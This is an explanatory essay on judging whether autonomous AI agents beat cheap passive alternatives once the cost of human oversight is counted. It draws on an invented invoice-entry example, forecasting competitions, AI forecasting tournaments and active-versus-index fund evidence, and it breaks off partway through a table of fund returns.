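# Evaluating autonomous AI agents against cheap passive baselines net of oversight costs

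## What is being compared: agents, cheap alternatives and the cost of checking

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by choosing its own actions, with little human direction. Most agents are built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use agents to write software, do office work, make forecasts and trade shares. For each use, a practical question is how much better off the user is with the agent than with the simplest reasonable alternative, after paying the people who instruct the agent, check its output and repair its mistakes.

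Suppose a small wholesaler receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and has to enter each one in its accounts (the figures are invented). An agent can enter all 1,000 with only a handful of mistakes. It reads each invoice, looks up the supplier, picks an account and enters the amount. The firm's bookkeeper also has a script that took one afternoon to write. It compares each invoice with the last one from the same supplier and, if the product codes match, enters the new invoice under the same account. Otherwise, it skips the invoice. The script enters 950 invoices, and the bookkeeper types in the other 50 by hand at six minutes each, which takes five hours.

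Nobody reviews the script's entries, since a program that only repeats an earlier decision has few ways to go wrong. The agent has many more. It might misread a total, pick a plausible but wrong account, or change a supplier's bank details because a forged invoice contained an instruction to do so. So the bookkeeper reads all of the agent's entries, at about half a minute each, and corrects the bad ones, which takes nine hours a month. Three bad entries still get through, and each takes forty minutes to fix later. In total, the agent saves the firm five hours of typing but adds eleven hours of checking and correction.

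The agent in this case can do the task, and it beats the cheap alternative by fifty invoices, but it falls short by about six hours a month once the time spent supervising it is counted. A demonstration in which the agent works through a pile of invoices shows only whether it can do the task, though it is easy to conclude from one that the agent also beats the alternative and is still better after supervision.

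In late 2026, AI agents can clearly do real work. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model does jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing website features. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Agents do less well when success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

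Coding agents are also speeding up AI research, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), though their performance remains uneven. Someone therefore has to check which parts of their work are good.

### Agents and passive baselines

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement to the 1970s and note that the leading companies still emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. An older definition in computer science covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Agents That Matter* that this would include a thermostat, and they prefer to treat agency as a matter of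 degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its environment and goals are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the language model, rather than a fixed program, determines what happens next.

That last property matters most when comparing an agent with its rivals. The bookkeeper fixed every step of the script in advance, whereas the agent picks its steps as it goes. When an invoice arrives without an order number, for example, it might search the firm's email for the original order. This freedom lets it handle the fifty unusual invoices that the script can't, but it is also why someone has to read the agent's entries. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for groups of agents that divide up a larger job. The comparison works the same way for a group, because the user still gets one result and one bill.

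An agent that needs little direction between steps can still require a lot of human work, because someone writes the instructions beforehand and someone reads the result afterwards. How much they do depends partly on whoever sets the agent up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) accordingly defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to run without its user, and separates this from how capable the agent is. The wholesaler could have the same agent ask for approval before every entry or report once at the end of the month. These arrangements would have very different costs and let through different numbers of errors. For this reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole configuration that people use, including the model, instructions, tools, memory and workflow. The wholesaler's configuration also includes a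 bookkeeper who has a list of entries to read.

A passive baseline is a cheap alternative that needs little or no judgement while it runs. Examples include the invoice script, holding an index fund, which buys the shares on a published list and keeps them, and forecasting that next month's sales will equal this month's. A passive baseline still has some cost and takes some judgement to set up and maintain. The bookkeeper used judgement to write the script and will need to use more when the firm changes its accounting software, but between those occasions the script runs without anyone thinking about it.

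Many evaluations compare agents with people instead. A note by METR on ways of measuring capability describes a metric of this kind, in which an agent's economic value is the money it saves compared with getting the same result from a person. Human labour is the "outside option", the thing the user would otherwise pay for. That is the right comparison if the user would otherwise hire someone, but at the wholesaler it would be badly misleading. If each of the 950 routine invoices took two minutes to type, entering everything by hand would take nearly 37 hours a month, and an agent that needs eleven hours of supervision and repair would look well worth using. The same agent, with the same error rate, does worse than the script. Because the result depends on the alternative, choosing the alternative needs as much care as measuring the agent.

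"Baseline" and "benchmark" have several meanings in neighbouring fields. Here, a baseline is an option that someone could choose instead of the agent. In AI research, a benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring method, such as OSWorld 2.0, on which OpenAI tests how well its models operate a computer. A benchmark of this kind is not an alternative to the agent, and an agent's score on it doesn't show what a script would have scored unless someone tests the script as well. In finance, a benchmark is usually an index, such as the S&P 500, against which investors judge a fund. An index is almost a baseline, but it is only a list with weights attached, so an investor who wants its return has to buy a fund that tracks it and pay that fund's (usually small) fee. METR uses "baselines" to mean the times that human experts take to complete its test tasks.

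### Gross gain and net gain

The gross gain is how much better the agent does than the baseline, before costs. At the wholesaler, it is fifty more invoices entered, or five hours of typing saved.

This has to be weighed against the oversight cost, which is the cost of all the human work spent instructing the agent, watching it, reviewing its output and correcting its errors. The bookkeeper's nine hours are an oversight cost. They are easy to overlook because the bookkeeper is already on the payroll and no bill arrives for the time, whereas the agent's computing costs are invoiced every month. A firm that judges the agent by what it pays the supplier will therefore leave out the larger of the two costs.

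The residual error cost is the expected loss from errors that get past review. The three bad entries, which take forty minutes each to untangle, make a residual error cost of two hours a month. The expected loss also includes rare, large errors. The loss may be trivial in most months, and then one month the agent sends a large payment to a fraudster. A short trial can miss such an error and make this cost look much smaller than it is.

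The net gain is the gross gain minus the agent's extra costs, including computing, oversight and residual errors. Extra costs are those the firm would not have had with the script. For the wholesaler, the net gain is five hours minus nine minus two, a loss of six hours before the computing bill. Setting the net gain to zero gives the success rate or review time at which the agent and the script break even.

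A negative net gain rules out only one way of using the agent, and the wholesaler has a better one. It can keep the script for the 950 routine invoices and give the agent only the fifty left over. The gross gain is still five hours, because those fifty are the only ones the script could not enter, but the bookkeeper now has fifty entries to read instead of a thousand. If each takes two minutes, since these are the awkward ones, and corrections take another forty minutes, oversight falls to two hours and twenty minutes. Even if the same three errors get through, the firm comes out forty minutes ahead before computing costs, a small gain that comes from using the agent only where the script fails.

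### Tests of ability and tests of deployment value

Most published results about agents come from tests of ability, which aren't meant for deciding what to deploy. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, in which scientists study which changes to a model's training or data make it more accurate, from downstream evaluation, in which a buyer chooses a system for a particular job. They think it sensible for scientists to leave dollar costs out of model evaluation. Prices fall over time and differ between suppliers, so a measurement that moved with them would be no use for comparing this year's model with last year's. A buyer, however, needs an evaluation that reflects current prices.

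Failures also count differently in the two kinds of test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this account, a failed attempt doesn't prove that the capability is missing, because the agent may have had a bad prompt or lost its connection. Someone studying what models can do is right to set such failures aside, but the wholesaler has to count them, because the invoice still hasn't been entered in the accounts.

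Tests of capability and tests of deployment value differ most in how they should treat human help. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) examines the upper bound of what agents can achieve, partly to give early warning of new capabilities. For that purpose, it recommends letting a human step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a server fault or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. This is good practice, because evaluators would want to know that a model could design a dangerous virus even if a login page would have stopped it. In a test of deployment value, though, the time a person spends clearing the obstacle is part of the oversight cost, and a result that leaves it out overstates what the agent is worth.

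Reliability matters more to a buyer than an average score suggests. METR's note on metrics says that going from 95% to 100% success can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One reason is that the user can stop checking at 100%, while at 95% someone still has to check every output to find the one in twenty that is wrong.

METR's time horizon measures ability, but people often read it as a deployment measure. The test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and the human times come from skilled people who are new to the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, most of which involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. A note for METR (2026) by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors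 adds that users can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The note also says that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI takes over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may then take longer to fix. To turn horizons into time saved, according to the note, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.

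Ability tests are still valid measures of what an agent can do, and an agent that cannot do a task at all will not have a net gain. But among agents that can do the task, the ranking by ability may differ from the ranking by net gain. The most capable model may be a poor choice for work that a script already does, and a much weaker one may be well worth deploying if its mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm.

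### Why forecasting and fund management are useful models

Forecasters and investors have worked on the same problem for decades. Forecasters test whether an elaborate statistical method predicts better than repeating the last observed value, and investors test whether a professional who picks shares does better than a fund that buys the whole market. In both fields, the simpler option proved much harder to beat than most experts had assumed.

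Forecasting and fund management have long records and scoring methods that people on both sides of an argument accept. A forecast's error is the difference between the predicted number and the actual one. A fund's return can be compared with the return of an index over the same years. Office work is rarely so easy to score. Two managers may disagree about whether a report is good, and neither may find out for months whether acting on it was a mistake.

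Fund management is also a useful model because the cost of the expert is visible. Investors pay fees and can compare funds before and after subtracting them. The cost of the people who check an agent's work is seldom recorded separately, so evaluators have to work it out before they can subtract it. Forecasting is the simpler case to begin with, because one can check a forecast with hardly any labour by waiting to see what happens.

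## Simple methods in forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, organizers give every team the same historical data, ask for predictions of what comes next, and score all predictions by the same rule. Researchers have run such competitions since the early 1980s and usually enter a few very simple methods of their own as passive baselines.

The simplest is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. (Forecasters also call it the naive forecast. For seasonal goods, they repeat the value from the same season a year earlier.) Exponential smoothing takes slightly more work. It keeps a running estimate and, after each new observation, moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

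new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed value − old estimate)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimate reacts to new data. At α = 1 the method is the same as the no-change forecast, while a small α averages over a long history, giving older values progressively less weight. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. Software can choose the version and settings for each product without anyone reviewing the products one by one.

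To compare a method with a baseline, forecasters often use a skill score:

skill score = 1 − (method's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect method scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose the wholesaler sold 100 crates of tinned tomatoes last week and sells 108, 96, 108 and 100 over the next four weeks. With α set to one half, the two simple methods perform as follows.

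| Week | Crates sold | No-change forecast | Error | Smoothed forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 108 | 12 | 104 | 8 |
| 3 | 108 | 96 | 12 | 100 | 8 |
| 4 | 100 | 108 | 8 | 104 | 4 |
| Average | | | 10 | | 7 |

Exponential smoothing has a skill score of 1 − 7/10, or 0.3, against the no-change forecast. Suppose a software firm offers a machine-learning model with an average error of 6.3 crates. Its skill score is 0.37 against the no-change forecast but only 0.10 against exponential smoothing. The firm could accurately advertise a 37% reduction in error, but a wholesaler that already uses exponential smoothing would get a 10% reduction.

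The best-known competitions are named after Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher who published the results of the first one with colleagues in 1982. It covered 1,001 series of business and economic data, and the elaborate statistical methods did not generally beat the simple ones. In the second, in 1993, forecasters received feedback and could revise their forecasts. The third, M3, compared more than twenty methods on 3,003 series in 2000, and according to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*, it established how accurate that method is. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* reports that Theta, another fairly simple method, had the lowest overall error in M3.

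M4, with 100,000 series, was the first M competition in which machine learning helped to win. The winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a neural network (Smyl, 2020, *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*). But M4 did not suit machine learning especially well. Elaborate methods tend to do better when they have a lot of closely spaced, related data to learn from, and nearly half of M4's series were monthly, while only about 5% were weekly, daily or hourly (*Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*). *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, by Bojer and Meldgaard, reviews six competitions with daily and weekly data. In these, combinations of models that learned from many series at once tended to beat methods that treated each series separately.

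### M5: Walmart's sales

M5, held in 2020, gave machine learning methods that kind of data. Teams had to forecast the next 28 days of 42,840 sales series from Walmart, the American retailer (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). Of these series, 30,490 recorded the sales of one product in one shop, and the rest were totals for larger groups of products and shops.

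The organizers of the M5 competition entered 24 baselines. The best applied automatic exponential smoothing to each product in each shop and added up the forecasts to get the totals. Only 7.5% of teams beat it. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, thought this deserved much more attention than the organizers' passing mention. The winning team was more accurate than this baseline on just 58.5% of the series, and the baseline beat all of the top five teams on 19.3% of the series.

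The best teams still won by a good margin on the official score. Ma and Fildes (2021) report in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* that each of the top fifty teams had an error at least 16% below that of the best baseline. This is consistent with the 58.5% figure because the two figures weight the series differently. About 71% of the series are single products in single shops, which often sell only a few units a day, so chance decides many of the comparisons. The official score gave equal weight to twelve levels of grouping, from single products up to Walmart's total sales, so the product level counted for only one twelfth. A method that is slightly better on most products and much better on the totals will therefore win by a wide margin on the official score.

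Kolassa suggests, as a provocation, treating 7.5% as the rough chance that a new method will beat exponential smoothing. That is probably too pessimistic for a serious project, because some teams may have submitted one attempt and lost interest. Kolassa fairly replies that if beating the baseline takes sustained work, a company won't do it automatically by setting up a machine-learning system. The cost of that work therefore has to be included in the comparison.

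The result also depends on Walmart's steady prices and small number of promotions. Exponential smoothing uses only past sales and doesn't account for planned promotions, so it would probably do worse at a shop that relies on them to bring in customers. A company can easily check this by running the baseline on its own data.

Even a clear gain in accuracy may be worth little if it changes no decisions. Kolassa gives the example of a shop that will sell three units of a product next week and has none in stock. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but if the product comes in packs of eight, the shop orders one pack with either forecast. If the shop already has six units, it orders nothing with either forecast. Of 929 products at a European retailer that Kolassa worked with, only 168 could be ordered singly, and the most common pack size was twelve.

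Shops usually stock for a busy day rather than an average one, so Kolassa used several simple methods to calculate, for each product, a level of daily sales that demand should exceed only 2.5% of the time. Depending on the method, between 73% and 90% of these levels were six units or fewer, which is still less than many packs. This suggests that pack sizes matter even when shops stock for busy days, but does not prove it, because the sales came from Walmart and the pack sizes from another retailer, and nobody simulated the actual orders. The organizers had cited studies in which small gains in accuracy led to much lower stocks, but Kolassa objects that these dealt with other settings, such as aircraft parts and a drug company's monthly sales. Kolassa accepts that accuracy matters during promotions, when a shop may sell far more than one pack.

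The M5 ranking depended partly on timing, because all the final scores came from a single 28-day period. Ma and Fildes rebuilt two versions of the approach most top teams had used, then tested them and three alternatives on five consecutive periods. For Walmart's total sales, one version ranked first of the five methods in one period and last in the next, while the other went from last to first. The team that placed fourth in the competition was surprised to do so well, because its method had performed poorly in the team's earlier tests.

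Both versions consistently did well on individual products, so the instability came from the totals. Ma and Fildes did not include exponential smoothing in this experiment, and their results do not suggest that it would have won in another month. But the results do mean that a company should not pay much more for the method ranked first than for the one ranked tenth based on one test.

### M6: shares and funds

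The next competition tested forecasts and decisions together. In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) asked teams to forecast 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. The competition ran live for twelve four-week rounds, beginning in March 2022, so nobody could have seen the answers in advance. The final ranking covered the 163 teams that had entered from the start.

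In each round, a team gave five probabilities for every asset, one for the chance that its return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, one for the second fifth, and so on. The baseline forecast gave 20% to each fifth for every asset, and so used no information. The scoring rule compares cumulative probabilities with what happened, so a forecast that misses by one fifth is penalized less than one that misses by four. Scores for an asset range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 0.8 for a team that is certain the asset will come top when it comes bottom. The equal-probability forecast scores 0.24 for an asset that finishes in the top or bottom fifth and 0.08 for one in the middle fifth, and its average over all 100 assets is always 0.16.

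Teams also chose how to invest, and they could bet on an asset's price falling as well as rising. The investment baseline was an equal-weight portfolio, with 1% of the money in each asset. The organizers divided each portfolio's return by how much that return varied from day to day, so that a team could not win just by taking large risks.

Of the 163 teams, 38 (23.3%) beat the equal-probability forecast, 47 (28.8%) beat the equal-weight portfolio, and 11 (6.7%) beat both. Twenty-five teams submitted the equal-probability forecast itself, and 15 submitted the equal-weight portfolio. Excluding those 15 raises the share that beat the portfolio only to about 32%. None of the 11 teams that beat both baselines improved on the equal-probability forecast by more than 2.2%.

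Among the 138 teams that made their own forecasts, forecasting scores and investment scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. This may be partly because the forecasts differed so little in quality, but many teams also seem not to have used their forecasts when they invested. Even the fifteen best investors did not put more money into the assets they had forecast most accurately. As with the packs of eight, a better forecast helped only if it led to a better decision.

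The choice of baseline also affected how well teams in the M6 competition appeared to do. The equal-weight portfolio gained 0.5% over the competition, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost more than 4%. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin et al., 2024) found that 28% of teams had a higher return than the equal-weight portfolio, but about 69% did better than the S&P 500. It also found that most teams did not significantly beat portfolios picked at random, so one year's results are weak evidence of which teams were skilful.

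### Forecast value added

In most companies, software produces a forecast, a planner changes it, and then managers change it again in a meeting. Forecast value added is the improvement in accuracy at each step over the step before, starting from the no-change forecast.

Suppose the no-change forecast has an average error of 20 units, the software's forecast 15, the planner's version 14 and the final version, after the meeting, 16. The software reduces the error by five units and the planner by one, but the meeting increases it by two. A company that compared only the first and last forecasts would find an improvement of four units and might be satisfied, although it would do better to cancel the meeting. It should also ask whether the planner's one-unit improvement is worth the planner's salary. Similarly, the value of having a bookkeeper check an AI agent's entries is the difference the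 checking makes to the agent's output, minus the cost of the bookkeeper's time.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) tested whether human adjustments improve forecasts, using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

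The difference between large and small changes probably arises because planners make large ones when they have information that the software lacks, such as the date of a promotion. Many of the small ones may be tinkering. If so, a company could keep most of the benefit and save most of the time spent on adjustments by asking planners to step in only when they have new information. This may be hard to enforce. Kolassa notes that a retailer can produce millions of forecasts a day, that a few will be badly wrong, and that people who see those few may stop trusting the whole system and start making their own forecasts.

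### AI forecasters against experts, crowds and prices

AI systems now enter forecasting tournaments alongside people. A typical question is whether OpenAI will file to go public before a certain date, and forecasters answer with a probability. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

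Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments for AI bots. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the Pros, on a scale where zero means equal performance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this gap is much too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

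The bots could not copy the Pros' forecasts because Metaculus hides them from the bots. Metaculus also picks the ten bots by their results on other questions, so the team's selection does not benefit from hindsight. However, the bots can search the web and may sometimes find a market price for a similar question.

A customer who chose a bot at random would do much worse than the ten best bots. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the Pros, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Nine of the ten had done so in the spring.

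Metaculus also runs simple bots, which are a useful cheap baseline for more elaborate ones. Each gives a language model one standard prompt and, typically, a summary of recent news. The prompt contains no crowd forecast, but it includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which is the idea behind the no-change forecast. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten and only one reached the top twenty. The winner that season ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the results of repeated attempts, so the added complexity now seems to have some value, at least before subtracting its running costs.

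AI forecasters are also compared with crowds. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that by May 2026 off-the-shelf models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast. Specialized systems have gone further. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. De Neufville was working with one of the companies that had entered. Because Metaculus normally displays the crowd's forecast, a good place in the Cup is weaker evidence of independent forecasting than a good result against the Pros, whose forecasts are hidden.

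ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half are generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on the market questions.

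Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so systems that kept improving were being compared with an old human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute had itself warned that the comparison was becoming less reliable, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that, with so many systems entering, one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

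On the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. The July report gives no score on these questions for a simple rule, such as assuming no change or using how often a series has risen in the past. The questions are about ordinary time series, on which simple rules have done well in the Makridakis competitions, so outranking superforecasters on them may be less impressive than it sounds.

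The market questions do have an obvious simple rule, which is to copy the market price or crowd forecast. ForecastBench gives entrants this figure as it stood ten days before the forecasts are due, and they could submit it unchanged. The superforecasters saw it too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, calculates what copying would score. The scores are from August 2026 and use the Brier Index, on which Epoch AI describes 100 as perfect and 50 as an uninformed guess.

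| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, shown the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did barely better than guessing, and even when given the price, they did worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the firm Vaticinus Research, reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the same test and found that larger models did no better.

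Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters both appear to have improved on the price. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with a harder standard, the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Cassi AI and the superforecasters both beat it when each was tested alone, but no entry clearly did after correcting for the 527 tests. It is also unclear what information Cassi AI's system had, because outside teams don't publish their prompts and a system with web access could have looked up a newer price.

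Market prices are hard to beat because they are usually quite accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts and prices generally matched how often events happened. Experts can sometimes do better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a provisional Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket. But Good Judgment sells forecasts and made the comparison itself, and 16 races decided on one night are a small sample.

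An AI forecaster's value to a user depends heavily on whether a good forecast is already available. If a market covers the question, the user can look up the price in a minute for free, although other people have paid to produce it. To be useful, an AI system has to forecast more accurately than the market price by enough to change a decision, and most entries on ForecastBench were no more accurate than the market.

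Most of the questions that matter to a particular company have no prediction market. The alternative may be a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A bot that forecasts as well as the Pros would be cheap by comparison. The best evidence that bots can do so comes from the Metaculus tournament, where they matched the Pros without seeing their answers. It is less certain that they would do as well on a company's own questions, many of which are conditional, such as what would happen to sales if the price went up. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still have to test.

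## Investment funds before and after fees

Funds publish their fees, so researchers can compare active funds, whose managers choose the investments, with index funds before and after fees. The difference in returns before fees is the gross gain over a passive baseline, and the difference after fees is close to the net gain. There is also an argument, using no data on any particular fund, that the average net gain must be negative.

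### Sharpe's arithmetic

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) divides everyone who owns shares in a market into two groups. Passive investors hold shares in every company, weighted by market value, so a company that makes up 3% of the market also makes up 3% of their portfolios. Everyone else is active, including amateurs who pick a few shares themselves.

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion at the start of a year, with passive investors owning $40 billion of them and active investors owning the other $60 billion. Over the year, the market gains 10%, or $10 billion. Passive investors own 40% of every company, so they gain $4 billion, which is 10% of what they started with. Active investors own the rest, so they gain the remaining $6 billion, which is also 10%.

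Active investors have higher costs because they pay for research and trade more often. If their costs are 0.8% a year and passive investors' costs are 0.1%, the active group earns less after costs.

| | Passive investors | Active investors |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at the start | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Gain before costs | $4 billion (10%) | $6 billion (10%) |
| Costs | $0.04 billion (0.1%) | $0.48 billion (0.8%) |
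| Gain after costs | $3.96 billion (9.9%) | $5.52 billion (9.2%) |

Active investors' skill does not change their average return before fees. If the market returns 10% and some of them beat it by holding extra shares that gain 15%, other active investors must hold less than the market proportion of those shares and earn less than 10%. The argument depends on one investor's gain over the market being another's loss, which is not obviously true of an agent's tasks, such as entering invoices.

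The arithmetic determines only the average return on active money. The active managers who beat passive investors after costs can control most of the active money, although Sharpe says they must control a minority. Suppose $45 billion of the active money earns 11% before costs and the other $15 billion earns 7%. Active money still earns $6 billion in total, but three quarters of it earns 10.2% after costs, which beats the passive investors' 9.9%. The arithmetic therefore doesn't determine how many funds will trail the market, so someone has to count them.

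Counts and averages can also seem to contradict the arithmetic when they measure something slightly different. Professional managers could beat the market as a group if amateurs lost enough to them. A simple average counts small and large funds equally, and small funds tend to buy smaller companies. The average fund looks good in years when small companies do well, even though the average dollar in active funds trails the market. Sharpe recommends weighting each manager's return by the money under management.

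### Passive investors have to trade

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe assumes a market that never changes, whereas real companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and join and leave indexes. Someone who bought the whole American stock market and then never traded would own only about 60% of it ten years later. Passive investors therefore have to trade to keep holding the market. Pedersen estimates this turnover at 7.6% of the portfolio a year for American shares, although the figure includes some mergers that may not require a trade. For bonds it is about 20%, because old bonds mature and new ones replace them.

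Passive investors may get worse prices than active ones when they trade. When the S&P 500 adds a company, every fund that tracks the index has to buy the shares at about the same time, so active investors can buy them first and sell at a higher price. Pedersen cites Petajisto's estimate that prices rose by an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day a company joined. Petajisto estimated that changes to the index cost S&P 500 investors at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year. Comparing a fund with the index won't reveal this cost, because the index is calculated from the same prices.

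New listings cause a similar loss. Companies have typically priced their shares 10% to 20% too low when first listing, and active investors who study the companies can buy more of the underpriced shares. New listings make up about 1.2% of the market each year, so Pedersen estimates active investors' advantage at 1.2% × 15%, or 0.18 percentage points a year.

As a group, active investors can therefore beat passive ones before costs, but probably not by enough to cover their higher costs. Suppose the passive investors in the example lose 0.25% of their $40 billion to the active investors through trading. That $100 million adds about 0.17% to the return on the active investors' $60 billion. After costs, the active investors still earn less, at 9.37% compared with 9.65% for the passive investors.

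The result would be different if passive investors held $90 billion and active investors only $10 billion. The same 0.25% would then transfer $225 million to active investors, a gain of 2.25 percentage points that would easily cover their costs. This is why Pedersen expects passive investing to keep growing but not to reach 100%. Someone also has to work out what companies are worth, or any company could sell new shares at any price.

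Sharpe's equality still holds for a period in which passive investors don't trade, an assumption Sharpe made in a footnote. Picking among a fixed set of shares still only moves money from one active investor to another. Pedersen cites two studies of mutual funds, which pool the money of many investors. Fama and French found that active funds roughly matched the market before fees and trailed it afterwards. Berk and van Binsbergen found that active funds beat the market before fees and matched it afterwards. Large institutions may do better, since another study found that their managers beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points before fees and 0.42 after.

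Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an investment firm, so he has an interest in defending active management. This makes his concession about mutual funds more persuasive and his case for institutional managers slightly less persuasive.

### Funds that close

To count how many funds beat an index, researchers have to decide how to treat funds that no longer exist. These funds are likely to have done especially badly, as Sharpe pointed out, so counting only the surviving funds shows a better record than investors actually had, an error known as survivorship bias.

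Counting only the funds that survive can greatly overstate how often active management beats the index. Lee, Zhang and di Gioia report in *SPIVA New Zealand Scorecard* that, of 17 New Zealand bond funds, nine disappeared over the fifteen years to the end of 2025, four survived but trailed the index, and four beat it. The four that beat the index were half of the surviving funds, but only 24% of those an investor could have chosen at the start.

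This scorecard and others in the series divide by the number of funds at the start, which counts every closed fund as a failure. That is a little harsh, since some good funds close too, but it is much closer to what an investor faced than leaving closed funds out. A survey of companies that still use an AI agent would have the same bias as a scorecard that left out closed funds, because it would miss the companies that tried an agent and gave up.

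### Results before and after fees

*SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) compares stock and bond funds with indexes over the ten years to the end of 2025. It calculates a mutual fund's return before fees by adding the fund's annual expenses back to the return that investors received. It also covers institutional accounts, which managers run for large clients, such as pension funds, that can negotiate lower fees.

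| Share that trailed the index over ten years | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Equity mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| Equity institutional accounts | 72% | 80% |
| Bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |
| Bond institutional accounts | 42% | 50% |

Most equity funds trailed their index even before fees, so fees can't be the main reason they did badly. Most bond mutual funds, however, beat their index before fees and trailed it afterwards.

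Part of the explanation is that bond funds' returns lie close together. Among institutional accounts in 2025, the gap in returns between the 25th and 75th percentiles was, on average, a fifth as wide for bonds as for equities. The next table shows why this matters, using five invented bond funds and five invented equity funds. It lists each fund's annual return minus the index's, in percentage points. Before fees, the equity funds' differences are exactly five times as large as the bond funds', and every fund charges 0.45 points.

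| Fund | Bonds, before fee | Bonds, after fee | Equities, before fee | Equities, after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | +0.05 | +2.50 | +2.05 |
| B | +0.40 | −0.05 | +2.00 | +1.55 |
| C | +0.20 | −0.25 | +1.00 | +0.55 |
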